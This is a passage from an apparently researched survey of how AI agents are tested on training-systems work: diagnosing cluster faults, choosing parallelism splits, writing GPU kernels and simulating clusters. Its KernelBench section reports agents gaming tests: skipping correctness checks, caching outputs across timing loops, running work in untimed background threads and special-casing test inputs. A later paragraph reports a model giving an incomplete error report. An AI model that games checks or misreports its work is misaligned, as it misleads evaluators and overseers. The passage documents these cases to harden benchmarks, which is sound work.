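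Scheinert and colleagues examined the mistakes of six methods. Five of them often blamed the gateway, where delayed requests pile up.

### How a training job differs

Serving is an easier case than training because the copies work independently. If one copy slows down, the others go on answering requests at their usual speed, and the slow one stands out. In synchronous training, the healthy GPUs have to wait. In the earlier example of eight GPUs, the metrics change as follows when one GPU slows down:

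| Metric | Seven healthy GPUs | Slow GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the collective | 100 ms, unchanged | Rises from 100 to 160 ms |
| Time in the collective | Rises from 20 to 80 ms | 20 ms, unchanged |
| Whole step | Rises from 120 to 180 ms | Rises from 120 to 180 ms |

A method like NSigma would find nothing useful in the step times, because they rise equally on every GPU. If it used the time in the collective, it would flag every GPU except the faulty one. Only the time before the collective identifies the faulty GPU, and an agent must know this to choose the right query.

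The order of events is also less helpful for diagnosing training jobs. OpenRCA accepts a start time within a minute of the true one, and much of its data has one reading per minute. That can be enough when a fault spreads slowly through a service, but a stall in a training job can spread in under a second, so every rank seems to stop at once in minute-by-minute data.

Dependencies in training runs also differ from those in cloud services. A request to an online shop might go from the gateway to the payment service and then to a database, so an engineer can follow the errors towards the database. In a ring of GPUs, each rank waits for its neighbour, so following the dependencies leads back to the start. Meta's fault finder avoids this by comparing which ranks have joined each collective operation. Ordinary service telemetry doesn't include this information.

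Failures in training runs have two diagnostic advantages over cloud incidents. Ranks with the same role do nearly identical work, so comparing them can expose a faulty one, whereas a payment service and a database normally behave differently. Engineers can also test an explanation by rerunning a deterministic job from a checkpoint. *Diviner* notes that investigators of cloud incidents have no such repeatable check. But rerunning a training job may require the whole cluster, and a rare hardware fault may not recur.

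| Skill | Tests that cover it | What training adds |
|---|---|---|
| Searching large amounts of telemetry | OpenRCA, ITBench, AIOpsLab | Records of every rank's collectives |
| Looking beyond the part that raised the alarm | OpenRCA, ITBench, AIOpsLab | Thousands of ranks with the same alarm |
| Tracing a failure to its code | DistDebug-Bench, DDBench | Ranks that take different paths through one program |
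| Interpreting GPU measurements | The serving study, without agents | Links between GPUs, and waiting that looks like slowness |
| Judging the loss and gradients | None | Spikes, bad data and silent data corruption |
| Weighing a repair against idle GPUs | None | Rollbacks that discard tens of thousands of GPU-hours |

An agent that settles on its first explanation in ITBench or DistDebug-Bench would probably do the same on a training cluster, so a low score is a useful warning. A high score is weaker evidence that an agent can diagnose training failures, because none of these tests includes a failure visible only in the trained model's quality, like the one caused by SmolLM3's repeated random seeds.

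## Parallelism planners and language-model agents compared

A training job can run without faults and still waste much of its hardware because engineers split the model badly. Choosing a split is easier to score than diagnosing a failure, since engineers can compare any two splits by how many tokens they process per second. They can also compare agents with parallelism planners, programs that search for a fast split and that existed before language models could attempt the task.

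### The search problem

Engineers have to choose the degree of each kind of parallelism, the number of sequences in a microbatch and which activations to recompute. The best combination is the one that trains fastest without running out of memory.

With 1,024 GPUs, the degrees of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism must multiply to 1,024. If each degree is a power of two, there are 66 possible combinations. Keeping tensor parallelism within a node of eight GPUs limits its degree to 1, 2, 4 or 8, which leave 11, 10, 9 and 8 ways to set the other two degrees, or 38 combinations in total. Four microbatch sizes and three levels of recomputation raise the total to 456. At 20 minutes per trial, testing them all would take the whole cluster about six days, or about 156,000 GPU-hours.

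Mixture-of-experts models have more possible settings. *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop*, a paper from AMD, counts around 10,000 valid settings for Mixtral 8x22B on only 64 GPUs, including choices of expert parallelism, pipeline schedule and communication software.

The choices also affect one another. The idle share of a pipeline, (p − 1)/(m + p − 1), is 19% for p = 16 stages and m = 64 microbatches. Suppose that a job on 1,024 GPUs uses eight-way tensor parallelism, 16 stages and eight data-parallel copies, with a batch of 2,048 sequences. Each copy gets 256 sequences, or 64 microbatches of four. Three changes could reduce the idle time or free some memory:

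- Halving the number of stages doubles the number of copies, so each copy has only 32 microbatches. The idle share barely falls, to 18%, while each GPU has to hold twice as many layers.
- Microbatches of one sequence cut the idle share to 5.5%, but the smaller matrix multiplications may use the GPU less efficiently.
- Recomputing all activations frees memory for larger microbatches or fewer stages, but adds about a third to the arithmetic.

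### How Alpa finds a plan

The best-known planner is *Alpa* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022), which splits the problem into two levels that match the structure of a cluster. Where it can, Alpa divides individual operations (by tensor or data parallelism) among GPUs with fast links and runs the pipeline across the slower links.

**Within a stage**, Alpa lists the possible ways to divide each operation, such as by rows or by columns. Each way has a communication cost, estimated as the number of bytes sent divided by the bandwidth. If one operation produces its result in a different layout from the one the next operation needs, the GPUs also have to convert it. Alpa minimizes

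(cost of each operation's chosen layout) + (cost of each conversion), summed over the stage.

Suppose the first of two operations takes 2 milliseconds by rows and 5 by columns, the second takes 9 by rows and 3 by columns, and converting between layouts takes 4. Choosing the fastest layout for each operation gives a total of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 milliseconds, but using columns for both gives 5 + 3 = 8. With thousands of operations to lay out, Alpa uses an integer-programming solver, a standard program for problems made up of yes-or-no decisions, to make this choice.

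**Across stages**, Alpa decides where to cut the model and how many GPUs each stage gets. If stage i takes time tᵢ per microbatch, a step takes

T = (t₁ + … + tₚ) + (m − 1) × (the largest tᵢ).

The first part is the time for one microbatch to pass through every stage. The remaining microbatches then finish one at a time, at the rate of the slowest stage. If every stage takes time t, the total is (m + p − 1)t. Each GPU works for mt of that time, which gives the idle-time formula. If one of 16 stages takes 20% longer than the others, a step with 64 microbatches takes 16% longer than it would with equal stages.

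There are more than a quadrillion ways to cut 80 layers into 16 stages, so Alpa uses dynamic programming, which builds the best solution from the best solutions to smaller problems. It fixes a limit on the slowest stage and finds the smallest total for layers k to the end on d GPUs:

F(k, d) = min over i and n of [t(layers k to i on n GPUs) + F(i + 1, d − n)].

Alpa finds the values of t by running the solver for single stages, then measuring the results or estimating them with a simple cost model. It rejects any stage that doesn't fit in memory, then repeats the calculation for other limits. The whole search took 40 minutes for a model with 39 billion parameters on 64 GPUs.

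Zheng and colleagues tested Alpa's plans on eight nodes with a total of 64 V100s, an older NVIDIA GPU. On GPT-style models, Alpa matched or slightly beat Megatron-LM, which they had tuned by trying every combination of its three parallelism settings. On mixture-of-experts models, it was 3.5 times as fast as DeepSpeed on two nodes and 9.7 times as fast on four. But that version of DeepSpeed had no pipeline parallelism for these models, so the speedup is better evidence for adding pipeline parallelism than for Alpa's search.

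Alpa finds the best plan at each level under its own cost model, but the combined plan may not be the best overall. Alpa leaves communication between stages out of the cost model, doesn't optimize how communication overlaps with computation, and takes the number of microbatches as given.

### Later planners and tuning by hand

Galvatron, also from 2022, times the layers on a single GPU and uses dynamic programming to pick a strategy for each layer within a memory limit. A later version also balances memory between GPUs. nnScaler (2024) lets engineers restrict the search with their own constraints and covers plans that earlier planners could not express. Other planners, such as Metis and Sailor, are designed for clusters that mix GPU types.

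Many teams still tune large runs by hand. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) describes the usual practice as trial and error, in which engineers launch jobs on several nodes, look for the bottleneck and try again, often over days. One reason is that a planner adds little for a uniform model. For GPT-style models, Alpa's dynamic programming gave every stage the same number of layers, so a rule that always divided the layers equally performed just as well. Training software also limits which plans can run. Megatron-LM, for example, requires the same split for every layer.

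Cost models can also be badly wrong. AMD compared the planner Calculon with measurements of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 of its GPUs. Calculon overestimated the speed with 1-byte numbers by 16% and underestimated it with 2-byte numbers by 42%. It therefore predicted that training with 1-byte numbers would be 2.9 times as fast, when it was 1.5 times as fast. On NVIDIA's A100s, AMD found an average error of under 4%, so part of the error came from the move to other hardware.

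The training software matters as much as the hardware. Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *CCL-Bench 1.0*, had an agent called CCL-Search tune a model with 8 billion parameters on 16 A100s, with 15 trials for each of two training programs:

| Training program | Best split found (tensor × data × pipeline) | Step time |
|---|---|---|
| TorchTitan | 1 × 4 × 4 | 1.50 seconds |
| Megatron-LM | 4 × 1 × 4 | 0.44 seconds |
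| Megatron-LM with TorchTitan's best settings | 1 × 4 × 4 | 1.3 seconds |

A planner given only the model and the chips as input would recommend the same split for both programs, which could make Megatron-LM three times slower than necessary.

### AMD's agent and its performance projections

AMD's projection program addresses poor cost models by measuring a small version of the job and calculating the rest. For example, a mixture-of-experts job with four pipeline stages and eight-way expert parallelism needs 32 GPUs. The program removes the pipeline, leaving eight GPUs, and then cuts the number of experts to one eighth, so that a single GPU does the same work per layer as each GPU in the full job. It times one layer of each type, simulates the pipeline schedule with those times and adds an estimate for the communication that the small version leaves out.

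The method projected 2,808 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GPUs, and the real job reached 2,946. For choosing a setting, it matters more that the projections rank the settings correctly, and the evidence for this is also good. AMD measured 23 settings across three models, on 32 or 64 GPUs, and for each model the setting with the highest projection was the fastest. If this holds more widely, evaluators could test agents on this task with one node and only occasional checks on a full cluster. But the projection assumes that different transfers don't compete for the same network links, so it could miss some problems that appear at scale.

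The tuning agent uses these projections as its scores. A fixed procedure first proposes 12 candidates, each changing one kind of setting. A planner model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the results and writes a hypothesis with a list of new candidates. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, tests them one at a time by calling the projection program as a tool, and keeps notes. The search is limited to four rounds of up to 25 candidates each, and the second model is instructed to stop after five trials without improvement. Candidates are rejected if a formula for memory use shows that they wouldn't fit.

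For Mixtral 8x22B on 32 GPUs, the agent found a setting that reached 4,402 tokens per second per GPU, 27% above AMD's published figure. But that figure was for 2-byte numbers, while the agent's setting used a 1-byte format, which is faster on its own and can affect training quality. The fixed procedure also used the 1-byte format, so it is a fairer comparison. Its best candidate had a projected speed of 4,036 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 4,908 for the planner model's first proposal.

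That proposal combined microbatches of one sequence, no recomputation and DeepEP, a faster communication library for mixture-of-experts layers. Part of the idea came from the model's instructions, which listed DeepEP as the first thing to try, with an expected gain of about 35%, and recommended little or no recomputation if memory allowed. The fixed procedure could not find the combination because it changed one kind of setting at a time. A simple grid over the procedure's own values for these three settings would have included the combination among at most 18 candidates.

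AMD also compared the agent with an exhaustive search modelled on Galvatron. All of these speeds are projections:

| Search | How it scored candidates | Best projected tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's agent | Measurements on one node plus calculation | 4,698 |
| Claude Code without AMD's framework | Measurements on one node plus calculation | 4,275 |
| Exhaustive search of 530 settings | Simulation only | 3,656 |
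| AMD's agent | Simulation only | 3,445 |

When both used the simulation, the exhaustive search beat the agent by 6%. The agent did better only when it had more accurate information from measured scores, and AMD attributes the gap to the scoring method. AMD did not run an exhaustive search with measured scores, which would have taken about 220 GPU-hours at the 25 GPU-minutes per trial it reports.

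For DeepSeek-V3, the agent first raised the projected speed from 1,017 to 1,869 by changing the pipeline, then to 2,808 by making the batch eight times larger. Larger batches leave less idle time, but they also change how the model learns, so the last gain isn't purely an engineering improvement.

### Google's ASAP

Google's system, described in *ASAP* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also proposes splits from measurements but doesn't test them. The researchers gave it profiles of three training jobs on TPUs, Google's AI chips. One agent looks for the bottleneck. Another searches a database of past improvements and a guide to scaling, then suggests three new splits. A coordinator passes work between the two agents.

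| Job | Original split | Agent's main proposal | Result of the experts' matching split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 TPUs, limited by computation | 8 model × 8 data × 8 sequence | 8 × 16 × 4 | 28% less computing time |
| 16 TPUs, limited by memory bandwidth | 1 × 4 × 4 | 4 × 4 × 1 | 1.43 times the throughput |
| 256 TPUs, limited by communication | 4 × 4 × 16 | 2 × 8 × 16 | 2.58 times the throughput, with a larger batch |

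In all three cases, the agent's proposal matched what Google's experts had already chosen. The first match proves little, because that case was in the agent's database. The agent had also described the original split as well suited to the hardware just before it recommended a different one. The other two cases were new to it and are better evidence that it can apply general principles. Still, the 16-TPU job has only 15 possible splits in powers of two, so an engineer could have tried them all. Google didn't compare the agent with any search program, and the matches don't show that the agent or the experts found the best split.

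### A comparison with equal budgets

ATTUNE provides the strongest evidence for agents. It gives a coding agent a working job and a budget of GPU-hours. The agent launches short runs on the real cluster, reads the logs and the training software's source code, and changes one setting or linked group of settings at a time. The agent can change any setting the software offers, including ones that planners leave out.

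Fan and colleagues compared it with OptiCo, an agent system limited to 11 settings, and with random search and Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that uses earlier results to choose each new trial. One version of Bayesian optimization also skipped settings that a formula predicted would run out of memory. Every method started from the same public settings and had the same budget, 530 GPU-hours for MiniMax-M2 on 64 B200s and 1,880 for GLM-4.5 on 128. The team ran each method three times per model:

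| Method | MiniMax-M2: average gain | Failed launches | GLM-4.5: average gain | Failed launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE | 164% | 23% | 34% | 24% |
| OptiCo | 22% | 24% | 0% | 19% |
| Bayesian optimization | 47% | 53% | 2% | 39% |
| Bayesian optimization with memory formula | 56% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Random search | 33% | 67% | 8% | 51% |

ATTUNE also used less than half of its budget on average. But the gains partly reflect poor starting points. The public settings for MiniMax-M2 were for reinforcement learning on 128 GPUs and kept the optimizer state in the servers' ordinary memory. They reached an MFU of only 3.2%, and ATTUNE raised it to 8.5%, which is still low. For two other models, NVIDIA engineers had tuned the public settings for the same kind of GPU. ATTUNE gained 6.8% on one and nothing on the other.

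The comparison also lacks a planner like Alpa, which would have used a cost model to discard most of the bad options before launching anything. Across these studies, no agent has competed with a cost-model planner on a real cluster under an equal budget:

| System | Compared with | Equal budgets? | Measured on the full cluster? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpa | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed with tuned settings | No | Yes, up to 64 GPUs | Zheng and colleagues |
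| AMD's agent | Searches in the style of Galvatron | Only in one case, with 30 trials | No, projections | *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* |
| ASAP | Google's experts | No | Only the experts' versions | Ding and colleagues |
| CCL-Search | No other search method | No | Yes, 16 GPUs | Ding and colleagues |
| ATTUNE | OptiCo, Bayesian optimization and random search | Yes | Yes, 64 and 128 GPUs | Fan and colleagues |

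AMD's one equal-budget comparison was lopsided. The 30-trial search had to stay with 2-byte numbers, while the agent could switch to the faster format.

### What each does better

A planner is the better choice when the cost model is accurate and the options are known, because it won't overlook a good option, as an agent can. ATTUNE's three attempts on GLM-4.5 gained 22%, 25% and 55%. The best attempt removed tensor parallelism, ran out of memory, traced the problem to the activations and retried with full recomputation. The other two never retried 16 pipeline stages with full recomputation, although they had been instructed to. A planner with a good memory model would have checked that combination. The search that used the memory formula had a low failure rate, which also suggests that agents should leave memory calculations to ordinary code.

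Planners are also safer, because a tool like Alpa changes only where the calculations happen. An agent that can change any setting may speed up a job by altering what the model learns. For example, one Megatron-LM option appears to affect only communication, but it also makes the software add up gradients less precisely. Fan and colleagues therefore put a check outside the agent's control. It refuses changes known to affect training, such as a different batch size, and rejects a job whose first-step loss differs from the original by more than 5%. In tests, it accepted all 460 legitimate runs and caught all 29 forbidden settings, but it missed all nine faults that left the first loss almost unchanged, such as a skipped gradient sum.

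The agent's main advantage is that nobody has to define every option in advance. When Fan and colleagues restricted ATTUNE to OptiCo's 11 settings, it did much worse on one of two smaller models, because the biggest gain came from a setting outside the list. It did about as well as before on the other model. Reading logs and profiles may help too, but the evidence is weaker. When the agent didn't have them, the average gain fell from 88% to 73% on one model and from 49% to 48% on the other, and both differences could be due to chance.

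An agent can also adapt settings to new hardware without waiting for someone to write a new cost model. ATTUNE, for example, adapted GLM-4.5's H100 settings to B200s. But an agent's knowledge from earlier jobs can mislead it. The team found that about a fifth of the lessons recorded from past runs were wrong, and one wrong entry kept an attempt on GLM-4.5 from reaching the best split. AMD's projections suggest another way to handle new hardware, which is to give a planner fresh measurements from the new machines. An agent could then add options that the planner lacks, and the planner could search the combinations.

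Agents might gain most by changing the training software itself, which planners can't do, but none of these studies tested that. ATTUNE's agent reads the source code to find out what a setting does, but it doesn't change the code or the GPU kernels.

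## KernelBench and other tests of writing fast GPU code

Changing the training software often means writing new kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs for operations such as matrix multiplication. Writing kernels is a popular test for agents because a computer can check and time each kernel within minutes, usually on a single GPU.

### Why memory traffic often limits speed

A kernel reads its inputs from the GPU's main memory, does some arithmetic and writes the results back. An H100 can move about 3.35 TB per second to and from memory, and its matrix units can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. A kernel that performs fewer than about 300 operations per byte it moves can't keep those units busy, because memory can't supply data fast enough.

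Multiplying two square matrices of width n takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes in a 2-byte format, or at most n/3 operations per byte. For a width of 4,096 that is about 1,365, so arithmetic speed is the limit. Many other operations do so little arithmetic per number that moving data is the limit. Engineers speed these up by fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel.

Suppose that a layer adds 1 to each of 100 million numbers and then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. An input of −3 becomes −2 and then 0, while an input of 5 becomes 6 and stays 6. In a 2-byte format, the numbers take up 200 MB:

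| Version | Read from memory | Written to memory | Time at 3.35 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kernels | 400 MB | 400 MB | 0.24 ms |
| One fused kernel | 200 MB | 200 MB | 0.12 ms |

The fused kernel applies ReLU to each sum before writing it, so the intermediate results never go to main memory. Both versions do the same 200 million operations, which would take only about 0.003 ms on their own. Fusion also saves the few microseconds it takes to start each extra kernel. *Multi-node Bert-pretraining* (2020) reports that GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, takes seven kernels without fusion and one with it.

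Experts can take years to develop the best fusions. FlashAttention, which fuses the steps of attention, appeared five years after the Transformer, the model design that relies on attention. Adapting it to the H100's generation of chips took another two years (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, *KernelBench*, 2025).

### KernelBench in 2025

KernelBench has 250 tasks. In each, a model receives a PyTorch program with the exact shapes of its inputs and has to return a faster version with the same output. The tasks come in three levels:

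- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication.
- Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which the model can fuse.
- Level 3 has 50 whole networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet.

The test program runs the original PyTorch code and the new version on five sets of random inputs, compares their outputs and times both. The main measure, fast_p, is the share of all tasks for which the new version is correct and more than p times as fast as the original. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and gets seven right, of which four are faster than the original and one is more than twice as fast. Its fast₀ is 70%, its fast₁ is 40% and its fast₂ is 10%.

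The first scores were low. DeepSeek R1 did best on Levels 1 and 2, beating PyTorch on 12% and 36% of tasks, and OpenAI's o1 did best on Level 3, with 12%. When models could read error messages and timings and try again, the best scores rose to 43%, 72% and 18% on the three levels. With 100 attempts per task and no feedback, DeepSeek V3 went from 4% to 37% on Level 2, but it never produced a correct kernel for 34 of the convolution tasks on Level 1. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that models had seen too little CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, which made up 0.073% of one popular collection of training code.

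### How faulty checks inflated scores

In the same month, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that generates many versions of a kernel and keeps improving the best ones. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. Users who tried them could not reproduce these speedups, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. The system had found a flaw in how the test program handled memory, which in some cases let its kernels skip the correctness check. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, compared this to marking one's own homework. Sakana admitted the problem within days, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

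Simple arithmetic can expose many false claims of this kind. In the ReLU example, a kernel 100 times as fast as the unfused version would have to move 400 MB in 0.0024 ms, about 50 times what an H100's memory can deliver in that time. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the test's developers, includes guidance for ruling out such physically impossible results. The update also makes some problems larger, because starting a kernel can take longer than the computation itself when the problem is very small.

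Stronger agents found other shortcuts. In early runs described in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), reported speedups sometimes exceeded 1,000 times because a kernel could save its first output and return it whenever the timing loop repeated. The developers then added rules against cheating to every agent's instructions. Agents tested with Lin, Modi and colleagues' *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) also moved work to background threads that the timer didn't measure. That test now uses several sets of random inputs and clears the GPU's cache (a small, fast memory) before every timed run. AMD's *AgentKernelArena* keeps all the measuring outside the agent's control, which is safer than relying on instructions that an agent can ignore.

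Even with accurate timing, a wrong kernel can score well if the test inputs vary too little. KernelBench drew its random inputs from between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checked for the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged, for a measured speedup of 374 times. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) caught such kernels by repeating the check with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1.

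They also found a larger source of inflated speedups that involved no cheating. KernelBench had timed PyTorch with a setting that kept 4-byte matrix multiplications off the GPU's fast matrix units. One line of code turns these units on, which makes the arithmetic slightly less exact. A model's kernel could therefore appear to beat PyTorch just by using them. On Level 2, correcting this lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter inputs lowered it further to 0.85. Over all levels, the two corrections lowered it from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch's on average.

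### Scores in 2026

Models now write correct kernels for nearly all of KernelBench. These results give each model five attempts per task, without feedback, and count the fastest correct one:

| Model | Level 1: correct | Level 1: faster than PyTorch | Level 2: correct | Level 2: faster | Level 3: correct | Level 3: faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 52% | 99% | 65% | 96% | 32% |
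| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 47% | 97% | 63% | 94% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75% | 34% | 96% | 59% | 92% | 24% |

GPT-5.5 beat the properly configured PyTorch on about half of the problems, though its average speedup was below 1. The average understates GPT-5.5's usefulness, since an engineer would keep PyTorch's version wherever the new kernel was slower. But 28% of its correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch did, which could force engineers to change how they split the model in a large training run. Zhang and colleagues ran the models in May 2026 and didn't let them test and revise their kernels, so current agents should do considerably better.

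Results differ greatly when models have more freedom and are compared with other baselines. Import AI (2026) reports that, in a test of generating text on one GPU, the speedups over an optimized PyTorch program were 18.7 times for Claude Fable, 14.4 for Claude Opus 4.8, 11.1 for GLM-5.2 and 4.3 for GPT-5.5. Fable put all the work for each new token into a single kernel, while the other high-scoring entries used 4 to 14 kernels.

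Laboratories use kernel tasks to judge how far their models could automate AI research. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (one model with two sets of safeguards), Anthropic (2026) reports a best speedup of 431-fold on a hard kernel task. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human work. The earlier Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 372-fold. Models now exceed the top human thresholds on every task in the same set except writing a compiler, so Anthropic no longer relies on the set to rule out dangerous capabilities.

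A genuine speedup of 431 times is possible only if the starting program wastes almost all of the hardware's speed. It can't be compared with a speedup over PyTorch, whose kernels experts have already tuned. Lin and colleagues score kernels against the limits of the hardware, so their scores don't depend on the starting program. Their 235 problems come from 124 AI models.

### Gains in whole models

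A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of a model. If the kernel takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole model becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. With f = 20% and s = 6.6, the result is only 1.2.

Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FastKernels*, measured both kinds of speedup. They had five agents improve kernels from 11 models that generate text, images and other outputs, competing with the expert-written kernels that companies use to run such models. They then put each agent's winning kernels back into the complete models. If a model crashed or gave badly wrong outputs, they removed the responsible kernels and tried again:

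| Agent | Speedup of layers tested alone | Models that ran correctly after removals | Speedup of those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 6.5× | 7 of 11 | 1.15× |
| Claude Code | 4.7× | 6 of 11 | 1.09× |
| KDA | 3.1× | 11 of 11 | 1.13× |
| Codex | 2.9× | 5 of 11 | 0.96× |
| Dr. Kernel | 1.0× | 9 of 11 | 0.98× |

When agents wrote the larger kernels to run on top of their own smaller ones, the best whole-model speedup rose to 1.25x. Language models sped up the least, staying within 6% of their original speed.

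Without any removals, only 22 of 110 combinations of kernels and models ran correctly. Most of the identified failures came from conflicts with the compiler or from input shapes that the isolated tests didn't use. Kernels could also interfere with one another. Of the 71 layers that had won when tested alone, 26 gave wrong results once the agent's own smaller kernels ran inside them. KDA uses the same Claude model as Claude Code but adds a planning and review procedure. Its layers were slower in isolation but worked in every model, and a test of single kernels can't detect that difference.

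Oliaro and colleagues left out two of the strongest systems, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and Meta's KernelEvolve, partly because they are not public. Both produce kernels for real use. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. In 2025, Google DeepMind had it choose how to divide the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training into smaller pieces. This made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By the formula above, the kernel had taken only about 5% of the total time. A 1% reduction is still useful in a large run, and optimizing the kernel took days instead of months.

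KernelEvolve writes kernels for Meta's recommendation models, which run on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and on Meta's own chips. Meta reports speedups of up to 17 times for single operations and says development takes hours instead of weeks. The time saved may matter most on Meta's own chips, which have far less ready-made code. KernelEvolve also produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks.

People still supervise such work. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, people designed the tests and stepped in when progress stalled, usually to suggest a bolder approach or supply a reference the agents had missed. They didn't review or edit the kernels.

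### Kernels that communicate between GPUs

Most of these tests leave out communication between GPUs, which can take a large part of a training step. A kernel that sends data while it computes can hide some of that time, but its author has to coordinate several GPUs and choose among several hardware routes for the data.

*ParallelKernelBench* (Chan, Paek and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 problems drawn from training software and other programs. Each problem starts with a program that uses PyTorch and NCCL, the standard communication library. The model has to replace it with a kernel that moves data directly over the links between GPUs in one node. The best model solved under a third of the problems on its first attempt. One successful kernel, which combined a matrix multiplication with an all-gather, took 88 microseconds, compared with 321 for the original program. The theoretical minimum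 on that hardware was 5 microseconds.

The researchers then let Gemini 3 Pro run its code, read the errors and revise. It went from 24 correct solutions to 35, of which 26 were faster than the original, but stopped improving after about 20 revisions. The revisions mostly fixed syntax, array shapes and simple crashes. The remaining failures came from a poor grasp of how ranks coordinate and the order in which they must communicate.

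CommBench, described earlier, also covers communication between nodes and compares each solution with expert code. With one attempt per task, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 57% of the 101 tasks and came within 5% of the expert's speed, or beat it, on 31%. Extra attempts changed the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro could revise its code several times for roughly the cost of GPT-5.5's single attempt, and it reached 66% correct and 46% at expert speed.

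Ma and colleagues found that many failures came from models not knowing a library. In one task, every model's code failed to compile because it used wrong or invented names from MSCCL++, a specialised communication library. An engineer would have looked these up, so an agent with the documentation would probably do better. Other mistakes were closer to what goes wrong in training. In one kernel by GPT-5.5, some threads waited for data from threads that could not start until the waiting threads had finished, so the kernel hung. This happened on a single GPU, which suggests that some coordination skills can be tested without a cluster.

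Outside researchers may have trouble testing the strongest models on distributed code. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards against requests to build distributed training infrastructure for frontier models. Depending on the product, such a request was blocked or went to the older Opus 4.8. An evaluator who didn't notice could treat a refusal, or the older model's answer, as evidence of Fable's ability.

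### Kernels as a proxy for training systems work

Like other training systems work, kernel writing requires an agent to profile a program, find what is slowing it down and know how the hardware moves data. Kernel writing also has a clear target, as does the search for a fast parallelism strategy. An agent whose kernels outperform those of experts inside complete models could save a laboratory a lot of computing time, regardless of its other abilities.

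But an agent gets far more feedback on these tests than it would on a large cluster. It can test hundreds of kernels on one GPU in a day, and the scores depend heavily on retries. On CommBench, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 20 tasks correct with one attempt and 42 with five. A 20-minute trial on 1,024 GPUs uses 341 GPU-hours, so an agent that needs many attempts would be expensive to run there.

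A kernel task also comes with a program that gives the right answer, and the agent is given the slow code. Engineers facing a loss spike have no correct output to compare with, and the cause may be in the data, the optimizer or a faulty chip. In AMD's job with a 1% slowdown, the agent's main achievement was discovering that a checkpoint-loading library was involved. Kernel tests don't require this kind of search, and they contain no rare hardware faults or problems that build up over weeks.

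KernelBench leaves out some of what training requires of kernels. It covers only the forward pass, while training also needs kernels for the backward pass. Its checks accept small differences from the reference output, but a small error in the same direction at every step can eventually destabilise a run. The checks also don't require a kernel to give exactly the same result every time it runs on the same input. ByteDance's search for defective GPUs depends on exact repetition, so a kernel that gained speed by adding numbers in a varying order could pass KernelBench and still make hardware faults harder to find.

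A high score therefore supports giving agents kernel work when good tests exist and someone checks the result in the full model. It is much weaker evidence that they could run a training job. At Anthropic, the model that reached a 431-fold speedup on the kernel task did not seem close to replacing the company's research engineers. Once, while monitoring a software release, it checked for only one kind of error and reported no sign of errors. After people knew that something was wrong, it investigated and still undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

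## Simulated clusters, replayed telemetry and injected faults

Unlike kernel tests, tests of other training work would be expensive if every attempt needed a large cluster. Suppose that a test has 100 one-hour tasks and that an agent tries each of them five times, since its results vary between attempts. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for V3, a cluster of 1,024 GPUs would cost

100 × 5 × 1,024 × $2 ≈ $1 million,

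while a single node of eight GPUs would cost $8,000. Evaluators who want to compare ten agents therefore have a strong reason to look for substitutes.

### Simulators

A cluster simulator predicts how long a training step would take on hardware the user may not have. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into five stages. The simulator splits the model according to the parallelism strategy, assigns the pieces to devices, works out which operations must wait for which, estimates the time for each operation and combines these times into a total.

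The last stage is difficult because communication can overlap with computation. Suppose the backward pass takes 10 milliseconds for each of two layers, and summing each layer's gradients takes 6. The GPUs can sum the first layer's gradients while they compute the second layer's, so the total is 10 + 10 + 6 = 26 milliseconds instead of 32. Only 6 of the 12 milliseconds of communication are exposed, meaning that the GPUs have no computation to do during that time.

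Simulators differ mainly in how they estimate the individual times. Calculon uses formulas, and vTrain uses measurements of real operations. ASTRA-sim, an open-source simulator, and Alibaba's SimAI also model the network in detail. Phantora runs the real training program for every rank but intercepts its calls to the GPU and the network, and needs only one GPU to measure how long each operation takes. Published comparisons with real hardware give these errors:

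| Simulator | Compared with | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ASTRA-sim | An all-to-all with 2 GB messages on 32 accelerators | 4.9% |
| ASTRA-sim | An all-gather with 8 MB messages on 128 A100s | 46% |
| ASTRA-sim | The same all-gather on 512 A100s | 530% |
| SimAI | Step times on up to 1,024 GPUs | Under 4% |
| Phantora | Published training speeds on up to 128 GPUs | 2.9% on average, 8.5% at worst |
| Charon | Training on a large GPU cluster | Under 3.74% |
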